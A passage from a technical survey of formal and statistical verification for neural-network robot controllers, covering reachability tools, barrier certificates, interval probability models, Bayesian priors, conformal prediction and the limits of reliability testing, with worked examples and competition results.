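3. Apply the dynamics to all these states and commands, which gives a set containing every state the system can be in one step later.
4. Check that the system cannot have entered an unsafe state, then repeat from the new set.

The computed sets usually have to be larger than the true ones, because the exact shapes soon become too complicated to store. The errors can then build up quickly. Suppose a robot is x metres from the middle of its lane, with x between −1 and 1. Its controller gives the command u = −0.5x, and the next position is x′ = x + u, so the robot halves its distance from the middle at every step. Interval arithmetic gives a range of [−0.5, 0.5] for u and therefore [−1.5, 1.5] for x′, because it again loses a connection, this time between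 the position and the command. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001 metres, but the computed range is about ±58 metres. If the lane ends 2 metres from the middle, the proof fails at the second step, although the robot never leaves the lane.

Taylor models avoid much of this loss. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) define a Taylor model as a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial usually expresses the current state in terms of the initial state. In the lane example, the position after ten steps is x₀/1024, with no error.

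Real dynamics include products, sines and other nonlinear functions, which produce remainders. Multiplying two Taylor models multiplies each remainder by the range of the other polynomial, and the two remainders by each other. If both polynomials range over [−2, 2] and both remainders are ±0.1, the remainder of the product is ±(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01) = ±0.41, about four times as large. In a loop, this error becomes part of the input to the next step. Tools limit the growth by moving some of the remainder back into the polynomial, or by dividing the initial set into small boxes and analysing each separately. The number of boxes rises steeply with the number of state variables.

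A network needs similar treatment. The tool Verisig rewrites a network with smooth activation functions as part of a system of differential equations, so that software designed for physical systems can analyse it together with the robot. Newer tools use linear bound propagation because its bounds express the command in terms of the state, which preserves the connection between state and command that intervals lose.

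### What closed-loop tools can prove

An annual comparison called ARCH-COMP tests these tools on small control problems. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported results for four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of their results for the three tools that used the same timing model, in which the controller holds each command until its next update.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
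|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its target height, 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, standard training, 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
| Same task, training for robustness | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
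| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking, 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

In the docking task, simulated flights look stable, but for CORA "the reachable set explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers halved the range of initial speeds. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe only for a set of starting states 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the original volume. CORA handled the full set, so JuliaReach's failure came from the tool, which shows why an "unknown" result is weak evidence of danger.

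For the robust version of the obstacle task, researchers trained the controller on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA's proof took 2 seconds, compared with 412 for the other version. This suggests that designers can make a network easier to verify while training it, which wastes less effort than discovering afterwards that no tool can analyse it.

Progress on these benchmarks has been slower than on single networks. The 12 tasks were the same as in 2025, and the lists of proved, violated and unknown cases hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

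Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, computed reachable sets while a robot was operating. Their planner compares many sequences of actions and penalises those with large reachable sets. To make this fast enough, they limited the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones, which lets a graphics processor analyse many sequences in parallel. They used the planner for a quadrotor and for a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, and tested the method on systems with up to 72 dimensions. When the model of how the block moves is a learned network, the computed set contains every position the model can predict, but it contains the block's real position only if the model's errors stay within the assumed bounds.

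### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

VerticalCAS, an ARCH-COMP benchmark, is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu. It advises a pilot to climb or descend, using nine networks, one for each piece of advice it may have given a second earlier. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The property requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds.

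Most advice leaves the pilot a choice of three accelerations. Because some tools couldn't efficiently follow every possible sequence of choices, the organisers allowed them to assume a fixed habit: the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The tools agreed on these results, and each answer took less than half a second:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
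|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

A hand calculation shows that no network could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If one aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 28.5 feet per second, and its pilot immediately pulls up that hard, the gap is 105.9 feet after one second and 93.5 feet after two. With an initial descent rate of 25.5 feet per second, the gap is 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two. The property is also stricter than safety requires because it ignores horizontal distance. The two aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation.

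The verifier's results were correct in every case, but interpreting the violations required a separate calculation. The proofs also need careful interpretation, because at 19.5 feet per second they cover two pilots with fixed habits. A pilot who changes habits from one second to the next could lead the networks into states that neither proof covers.

### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, and its errors grow with every step. A barrier certificate avoids both problems. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

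- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state x′ also has B(x′) ≤ 0.

The value of B starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system can never become unsafe. For the robot in its lane, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. It is at most 0 for every starting position and equals 1 at the edge of the lane. The robot halves its distance from the middle at each step, so if it starts a step within 1 metre of the middle, it also ends the step within 1 metre. These three short checks prove that the robot is safe for all time, whereas interval arithmetic failed after two steps.

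Finding B is the hard part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that uses a neural network as the certificate. The method trains the network on sampled states until it appears to satisfy the conditions, and a solver then checks whether they hold for every state. If they don't, the cycle repeats. The training doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the solver checks its result. Abate notes that this approach avoids dividing the state space into a finite model, which can become enormous. But if the search finds no certificate, the system may still be safe.

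The 2026 network competition showed that the check is essential. One of its benchmarks contained trained certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and six invalid. Another benchmark concerned the stability of a quadrotor controller, which engineers prove with a similar kind of function. Two tools solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 violations, and no other tool produced any proofs. However, the proofs apply to a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion, which the benchmark's designers used in place of the equations so that the tools would only have to handle ReLU.

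### Certificates for random disturbances

Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no useful upper limit, or have one so high that nothing could be proved safe against it. A certificate can still bound the probability of failure if the distribution of the disturbance is known. The conditions change as follows:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x).

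A quantity that never rises on average is known as a supermartingale. If the system starts in state x₀, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀). The argument takes four steps:

1. Follow the system for N steps, but freeze it if it reaches an unsafe state. Call the final value of B in this process M.
2. B does not rise on average in any step, and freezing does not change it, so E[M] ≤ B(x₀).
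3. M is at least 1 in every run that reached an unsafe state and at least 0 in every other run, so E[M] ≥ P(unsafe within N steps).
4. Together, these give P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ B(x₀). The right-hand side doesn't depend on N, so the bound also holds for unlimited time.

Suppose a robot is d steps from the edge of a platform. At each move, it goes one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step towards it with probability 1/3. Take B(d) = (1/2)ᵈ, which is 1 at the edge. The expected value after one move is

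2/3 × (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/3 + 2/3) × (1/2)ᵈ = (1/2)ᵈ,

so B does not rise on average. A robot that starts ten steps from the edge therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling off. The platform can be infinitely wide, which would give a Markov chain with infinitely many states.

This certificate covers every state and all time, as a worst-case proof does, but unlike such a proof it depends on the probability that the robot moves towards the edge. If that probability is 0.4 instead of the assumed 1/3, the chance of a fall is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58. Somebody has to measure the probability, and allow for measurement error, before the bound can be applied to a real robot.

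### The racing car and the reflective walls

A proof covers only the system that the engineer modelled. *Case Study* (2019) describes how researchers tested this limit in practice with the F1/10, a small racing car that can reach 40 miles per hour. The car drives through a corridor where every turn is a 90-degree right. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. A neural network turns these distances into a steering command. The researchers held the throttle constant to keep the dynamics and the verification manageable.

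According to *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Ivanov and colleagues trained several controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation and verified that they were safe in the simulated corridor. When they drove the car in a similar real corridor, it had accidents. Some laser beams bounced off metal and other reflective surfaces, so the scan showed a gap where there was a wall. When the researchers covered the reflective surfaces, the car had significantly fewer accidents.

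That last step changed the surfaces and left the controllers alone, so it is good evidence that the reflections caused many of the accidents. The proofs were valid, but they relied on the assumption that each beam measures the distance to the nearest wall, which was sometimes false in the real corridor.

Even a small difference in the model can reverse a result. In one ARCH-COMP task, a controller has to bring a pendulum within a certain range of angles in half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it succeeds if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can analyse only controllers that react continuously, and it found that the same network fails under that assumption. Both results are correct, and an engineer would need to know how the real controller is timed to tell which one applies.

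Advocates of proof can fairly reply that every method assumes something about the world, and that a proof at least requires the engineer to write the assumptions down. Once the corridor tests had exposed the false assumption, the researchers knew they had to include reflections in the LiDAR model. An engineer can also widen the model in advance by adding disturbances, and the proof then covers every system that stays within them. But nobody had listed reflections before the car encountered them, and adding disturbances for everything that might go wrong can make the property impossible to prove. For example, if the model allows any beam to report a gap at any time, nobody can prove that a car steering by LiDAR alone will stay off the walls.

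### When the computer rounds

The mathematics of a proof usually assumes exact numbers, but the computer on the robot rounds them. A common 32-bit format can't store every whole number above 16,777,216. Adding 1 to that number gives 16,777,216 again. Now take the network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

with x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic y = x, so a verifier can prove that y is always at least 0.5. On 32-bit hardware, y is 0 for every one of these inputs. Training would hardly produce such a weight, and rounding errors in real networks are normally tiny. But they occur in every layer, and they can matter when a property holds only by a narrow margin. They also depend on the hardware and on the order in which it adds the numbers, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

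Rounding has also caused problems in the network competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a violation if it met the property's conditions to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer doesn't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers concede that their own run also rounds numbers, so a borderline case might give a different result elsewhere.

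Verifiers are programs and can contain ordinary bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists eight teams in the competition, and by 2026 there were eleven teams with 13 tools. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 of these answers, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one, in a benchmark where violations are hidden in places the usual searches are unlikely to find. It solved the other 59 problems in that benchmark and 3,164 across the main track, so its error rate is very low, but the error still matters because the argument for proof was that rare failures count.

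Engineers can guard against rounding by proving slightly more than they need. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, a proof that y ≥ 0.501 in exact arithmetic ensures that y ≥ 0.5 on the robot. A verifier can also round its own bounds outwards at every step, so that rounding errors can only widen them. Neither precaution protects against a bug in the verifier. Tools that report a violation must already supply the input that causes it, which others can check. To catch bugs in the remaining cases, the organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is a good candidate for such checks. It solved 3,108 problems with no penalised answers, but its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. With a checkable proof for each result, users would not have to trust the code or the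 model that wrote it.

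## The case for putting bounds on the probabilities

The three-look robot collides once in a thousand approaches if its network misses exactly 10% of obstacles. Suppose the 10% figure comes from a test in which the network missed 10 of 100 images. A network with a true miss rate of 8% or 14% could easily have produced the same count. A third group of engineers therefore replaces each probability with a range that the data support, then proves the property for every value in the range. The result is still a probability, but the proof covers a set of models, much as worst-case verification covers a set of inputs.

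Badings (*Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, 2025) separates two versions of this idea. In the first, the engineer knows only which values an unknown probability could take, and the property has to hold for all of them. In the second, the engineer also has a probability distribution over those values, and the property has to hold with high probability under that distribution. Most of the methods below use the first version, but the second becomes hard to avoid when there are no failures to count.

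### What 100 images can support

If a detector misses 10 of 100 images, a standard 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0.049 to 0.176. The probability of 10 or fewer misses would be 2.5% if the true rate were 0.176, as would the probability of 10 or more if it were 0.049.

The robot's collision probability, m³, rises with its miss rate m, so it ranges from 0.049³ = 0.00012 to 0.176³ = 0.0055. The upper end of the miss rate is less than twice the estimate, but cubing it makes the worst-case collision probability more than five times the original figure of 0.001.

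A check against a range can have three outcomes. If the designer accepts one collision in 100 approaches, the robot passes for every miss rate in the interval. If the limit is one in 10,000, it fails for every miss rate in the interval. If the limit is one in 500, it passes for some miss rates and fails for others, so the engineer needs more images. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 images, the interval shrinks to about 0.094 to 0.106 and the worst-case collision probability falls to 0.0012, which meets the one-in-500 limit.

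Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, get the same three answers for systems with unknown equations of motion. They learn the motion from noisy measurements, divide the state space into a finite number of cells and build an interval MDP. Each probability range allows for errors in the learned motion and for the error from treating a whole cell as one state. A model checker then sorts the starting states into those that satisfy the property, those that violate it and those it can't decide.

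### Many intervals at once

A 95% interval misses the true value in up to 5% of repetitions. That may be acceptable for one interval, but a model with 50 estimated probabilities could easily have two or three intervals that miss the true value. If the 50 data sets are independent and each interval is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error, α, by the number of intervals, n. Each interval then fails with probability at most α/n, and the probability that at least one fails is at most n × α/n = α. This is called a union bound, and it holds even if the errors in the intervals are related. For 50 intervals and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.9%.

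Suppose the three-look robot's miss rate depends on distance, so the engineer tests 100 images at each of the three distances and finds 10 misses in each set. Each interval now needs a confidence of 98.3%, which raises its upper end from 0.176 to 0.194 and the worst-case collision probability from 0.0055 to 0.0073. With 50 distances, the upper end would be 0.234. Stricter confidence levels therefore widen the intervals only gradually. A bigger difficulty is that every new state needs its own data, as with the extra checks in DeepDECS.

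### Choosing the worst distribution

If a state has only two possible next states, the worst case is simply one end of the interval. With three or more, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so they can't all take their worst values at once. Suppose a robot has just looked at an obstacle and can now be in one of three situations (the numbers are invented):

| Next situation | Chance of collision from there | Allowed range | Worst choice |
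|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.70 |
| Approaching slowly | 0.1 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.15 |
| Approaching fast | 0.4 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.15 |

The worst choice takes two steps to find:

1. Give every situation its minimum. This uses up 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.80.
2. Hand out the remaining 0.20, starting with the most dangerous situation. "Approaching fast" can take 0.10 before it reaches its maximum, and "approaching slowly" takes the other 0.10.

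The worst-case chance of collision is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.075. Starting with the safest situation instead gives the best case, 0.025.

Robust value iteration does this for every state, updates the table with the new values and repeats until they stop changing. The ranking of states by danger can change between rounds, so the algorithm has to choose the worst distribution again each time. If the robot's controller can choose between actions, the algorithm picks the one with the best worst case.

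Each round of robust value iteration only requires sorting the possible next states, so the method can handle large models. It avoids the growing formula that stopped FACT after four steps of the taxiing aircraft, but it can give the same unknown a different value each time that unknown appears. For example, a car might miss an obstacle at first, then detect it late and brake so hard that the car behind hits it. If the miss rate is the same at both looks and lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of this failure is at most 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Robust value iteration uses a miss rate of 0.3 for the first look and 0.1 for the second, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, a sound upper bound but a higher one than necessary.

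More seriously, a chain with ranges still doesn't account for runs of errors, because the interval allows only for uncertainty about the average miss rate. Suppose fog covers the road in 10% of approaches, and the network misses everything in fog and nothing in clear air. The average miss rate is 0.1, well inside the interval, but the robot collides in 10% of approaches, far above the supposed worst case of 0.55%. In an experiment described later, Cleaveland and colleagues checked the probabilities computed from interval models of the emergency-braking car.

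### Estimating the rate of an event nobody has seen

Engineers usually have no data on a robot's catastrophic failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after such a failure, so earlier data no longer apply. The failures may also be too rare to appear in any realistic amount of testing. Standard Bayesian estimates can then be very optimistic, because they start from a complete prior distribution (a description of how likely each value is before any data are seen), and without failures the estimate depends heavily on which prior the engineer chose.

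*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this situation and a trial of it on a simulated underwater robot. The method uses continuous-time Markov chains, in which each possible move has a rate instead of a probability per step. If several moves are possible, the probability that a given move happens first is proportional to its rate. For example, if a robot finishes cleaning at a rate of 0.5 per hour and damages something at a rate of 0.001 per hour, the probability that damage happens first is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.2%. An interval continuous-time Markov chain gives a range for each rate, and a model checker turns these into a range for the probability of completing the mission.

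The method has two estimators. The one for regular events, such as a failed attempt at cleaning, starts with an expert's guess λ₀ and a number t₀ that states how many hours of observation the guess is worth. After n events in t hours, the estimated rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

This is a weighted average of the guess and the observed rate n/t. Experts rarely agree on exact values for λ₀ and t₀, so the engineer enters a range for each and computes the lowest and highest results.

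In the underwater mission, the researchers set λ₀ at about 0.016 to 0.018 and t₀ at 10 to 20. If the robot then had one failure in 10 units of time, the estimate would rise to between 0.044 and 0.059. This range is about nine times as wide because the observed rate of 0.1 conflicts with the guess, so the result depends on how much weight the guess gets. The widening is a useful warning that the robot's surroundings may differ from what the experts expected. The range narrows again with more data, but this can take a long time if the experts were confident and wrong.

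### Partial priors

The second estimator is for events that haven't happened. It needs only a few statements from experts, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most one failure in 10,000 hours". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and Zhao and colleagues prove how low and how high the estimate can be across all of them.

The argument for the upper bound is short if the experts make just one statement. Let ε be the stated rate and θ the experts' confidence, and suppose the robot has worked for t hours without a failure.

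1. If the true rate is λ, the probability of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−λt).
2. The most pessimistic prior puts all of the θ exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ at some higher rate, ε + δ.
3. By Bayes's rule, the average rate after the failure-free hours is ε + (1 − θ)δe^(−δt) / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−δt)].
4. Whatever δ is, δe^(−δt) is never more than 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718, and the denominator is never less than θ. The average rate is therefore at most ε + (1 − θ)/(eθt).

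With ε at 1 per 10,000 hours and θ at 0.9, the bound is 5.1 per 10,000 hours after 100 failure-free hours, 1.4 after 1,000 and 1.04 after 10,000. It never falls below 1, however long the robot works without a failure, because the experts did not rule out a rate of exactly 1. The simplified formula that Zhao and colleagues offer for robots with little computing power is slightly looser and levels off at ε/θ, or 1.1. Experts who want the bound to fall below these limits have to justify a smaller ε before the robot starts work.

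Zhao and colleagues' proof bounds the average rate that someone should expect after seeing the data, although they describe their intervals as containing the true rate. The true rate can be higher than the upper bound. In this example, the experts' statement is compatible with a 90% chance that the rate is 1 per 10,000 hours and a 10% chance that it is 2. After 10,000 failure-free hours, there would still be a 4% chance that it is 2, nearly double the upper bound of 1.04. The average is still a sensible way to predict the risk of the next short mission.

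### The underwater mission

The simulated robot inspects six chains that anchor floating wind turbines to the seabed. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot. After a failed attempt, the robot can try again or skip the chain.

Zhao and colleagues required the robot to clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage during the mission at or below 5% and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery. Before every attempt, the robot updates the ranges for its rates and rechecks every plan that includes cleaning the current chain.

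In one run, the robot had eight such plans when it reached the third chain. All eight met the requirements, so it chose the one that cleaned the most chains, but the attempt failed. Seven plans still qualified for the second attempt, and the robot picked one of the best three at random. That attempt also failed. The failed attempts had drained the battery, so the energy limit ruled out the more ambitious plans, leaving five for the third attempt. This time the robot cleaned the chain.

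The supplement by Zhao and colleagues (2023) describes what happens if the failures continue. The range for the probability of avoiding catastrophic damage widened slightly over the first three attempts, but its lower end stayed above 0.95 for the most ambitious plan. On the fourth attempt, the lower end fell below 0.95, no plan met the requirements any longer, and the robot moved on to the next chain.

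The computed range for the mission widened as the robot gained experience. The researchers treat the successful cleaning of a particular chain as a one-off event, so they estimate its rate with partial priors, as they do for damage. The longer the robot works without success, the lower the cleaning rate could be. A low cleaning rate means more time near the chain, where damage can happen. The bounds on the damage rate also fall as time passes without damage, but more slowly, so the range widens.

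The result also depends heavily on a small part of the prior. For the damage rate, the researchers assigned a probability of about 88% to values below roughly 10⁻⁸ and about 10% to values between there and roughly 10⁻⁷. The remaining probability, up to 2%, covers higher values, with no upper limit. If it is 2%, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0008 after 10 units of time without damage, thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁷. Nearly all of the bound therefore comes from the 2% about which the experts said nothing. This treats ignorance cautiously, but changing the 2% to 1% would halve the bound, and it's hard to see how anyone could justify one number over the other. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even vague priors can be difficult to establish.

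The runs show that the robot responds sensibly to unfavorable information, but they don't test the 5% limit. Testing it would require simulating many missions with a known damage rate and counting how many ended in damage.

### Bounding the errors and proving the rest

Worst-case verification of a closed loop needs a limit on how wrong the perception network can be, and nobody can derive a useful limit for a camera from first principles. Conformal prediction computes a limit from past errors. An engineer can then use that limit in a reachability tool, which treats every error up to the limit as possible.

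Suppose the engineer has N past errors and wants a bound that a new error will obey with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the N + 1, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. The probability that it is no greater than the k-th smallest past error is therefore at least k/(N + 1). To make this at least 1 − α, the engineer takes

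k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. With 19 past errors, the bound is the largest error. With fewer than 19, k is greater than the number of past errors, N, so there is no finite bound. The calculation works for any network and any distribution of errors, which explains much of the method's appeal.

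### Why a trajectory is harder

The errors along a single trajectory aren't exchangeable, because their order matters. A car driving through a corridor may estimate its position well on the straight and badly near the corner, so its error tends to be larger at step 30 than at step 1. Successive errors also resemble each other, because the car sees almost the same scene from one step to the next. An engineer who pooled all the errors from a few runs would therefore have much less independent evidence than the number of errors suggests.

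Whole runs are exchangeable if they all start in the same random way and use the same controller. The engineer can therefore compare the error at step 30 of a new run with the errors at step 30 of earlier runs, and do the same for every other step. For all T bounds to hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α, a union bound requires each to hold with probability 1 − α/T. With 90 steps and α = 0.05, that is 99.94% per step. The formula for k then gives no finite bound with fewer than 1,799 runs. With exactly 1,799, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step, so a single unusual image can determine it. Reachability analysis compounds the problem, because a loose bound at one step enlarges the set of states from which the next step begins.

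Another option is to apply conformal prediction to only the largest error in each run. This needs no union bound, but the worst moment of the run then determines the limit for every other moment. Time-based methods improve on this by weighting steps differently.

### Bounds for different places

The size of the error often depends more on where the robot is than on how long it has been moving. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore divide the state space into regions and compute one bound for each:

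1. For every recorded run, find the largest perception error that occurred while the robot was in region i.
2. Apply the formula for k to these errors, with a permitted failure probability αᵢ. This gives a bound ηᵢ for the region.
3. Choose the αᵢ so that they add up to α. By a union bound, a new run then obeys the bounds in all regions with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Compute reachable sets, allowing any error up to ηᵢ whenever the robot could be in region i.

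If all the errors in a run stay within their bounds, the reachable sets contain every state the run visits. The whole run therefore stays inside the sets with probability at least 1 − α. The union bound now covers perhaps seven regions instead of 90 steps, so each region needs only about 99.3% confidence.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It favours small bounds in regions that the robot visits often and early, because early errors have the most time to grow. The researchers choose the regions using one set of runs and compute the final bounds using another, because using the same runs for both could make the errors look smaller than they are.

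They tested the method on two systems, aiming for 95% on each. Mountain Car is a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image. The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car, similar to the one that had trouble with reflective walls. It takes a corner using 21 LiDAR distances, a network and a filter that combines successive estimates. The researchers generated 4,000 runs for each system and kept 2,000 for testing. The table compares their smallest reachable sets with those from a time-based method. Size is the total width of the sets over 90 steps for Mountain Car, and their total area over 50 steps for the racing car.

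| System and method | Set size | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the new method made the sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. The extra time came from reachable sets that overlapped several regions, because the tool has to follow each possibility separately. With only two regions, the sets were about 9.5 or larger, much worse than with the time-based method.

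Geng and colleagues call the improvement significant in both studies, but for the racing car the difference in area is only half a percent. However, they used the new method to prove that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.82 for the time-based result in the table. The new method's error bounds also held in more of the test runs, 97.5% against a target of 95%, which suggests that the bounds could be tighter still.

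The racing car was slow to verify for another reason. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. If the error could have either sign, the tool has to follow both turns, and the number of cases can double again at the next step. The researchers limited this by merging similar cases. Allowing at most 25 cases at a time instead of 300 cut the verification time from 213 hours to 49, but increased the area to 3.885 m² and reduced the proven distance from the walls to 9 centimetres.

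Each of these bounds applies only to the controller used in the runs that set it. If an engineer changes how the car steers, it will visit different places and its observations will differ, so the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. The same is true if the surroundings change, as a later section explains. In the Mountain Car study, the researchers blurred the images to make the task more realistic, and the network had not trained on blurred images. But they also blurred the images in the runs that set the bounds, so the study tested whether the method works with a poor network, not what happens when conditions change after the bounds are set.

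### Two probabilities in one guarantee

With 95% confidence, the three-look robot's probability of collision is at most 0.0055. In general, such a guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − α in the data, failure has probability at most β". Here β limits how often the robot's approaches end in a collision, and α limits how often the procedure that produced β gives a wrong answer. If engineers applied the procedure at 95% confidence to a thousand different networks, up to about 50 of the intervals could miss the true rate, and the results would not show which ones.

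Advertising a β of one in a million while leaving α at 5% would therefore be misleading. α can be reduced a lot with a fairly small increase in β. For the robot with 10 misses in 100 images, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes α 50 times smaller and increases β from 0.0055 to 0.013.

Conformal prediction normally gives a single probability that covers the chance in both the past runs and the new one. If an engineer uses the largest error in 100 runs as the bound, a new run will exceed it with probability at most 1/101, or about 1%, but this is an average over lucky and unlucky sets of 100 runs. A nested guarantee for the same bound is weaker. If more than 3% of all possible runs exceeded the bound, all 100 recorded runs came from the other 97% or less, which has a probability of at most 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of new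 runs will exceed the bound.

Skovbekk and colleagues object that the confidence in many of these guarantees is not a probability about the system itself. The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true miss rate, and any one interval either contains it or doesn't. People deciding whether to let a robot onto the road usually want to know how likely that particular robot is to be safe. Answering that requires a prior, as in the Bayesian methods, and two experts with different priors can reach different answers from the same 100 images.

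## The case for operating evidence and runtime safeguards

Every calculation so far describes a model that leaves something out. The racing car's proof omitted reflective walls, and the three-look robot's Markov chain omits fog. A fourth group of engineers expects any model of a complicated robot to have such gaps, and expects them to matter most for rare accidents. They would base their confidence on the robot's operating record and on a safeguard simple enough to check completely.

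In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had already pointed out that a Markov model of a program usually takes its transitions from the design. The model therefore leaves out cases where the program does something the designer never planned, or where the specification omitted something. Proofs have a similar weakness, as the reflective walls showed. Engineers in other fields allow for such gaps by making a structure stronger than the calculation requires. Littlewood and Strigini saw no general equivalent for software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load.

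### Three divided by p

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs a test that a robot with a rate of p or more would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the robot needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

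The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing a rate below one failure in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or about four months for a thousand robots. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours takes 342,000 years for one robot and 342 years for a thousand. One failure during the test raises the required amount of testing from 3/p to about 4.7/p. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real operation, that nobody changes the robot during the test and that somebody notices every failure.

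The most commonly quoted target for catastrophic failures in civil airliners is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a critical system with this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems.

### Why cleverer testing didn't help

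In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system has an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

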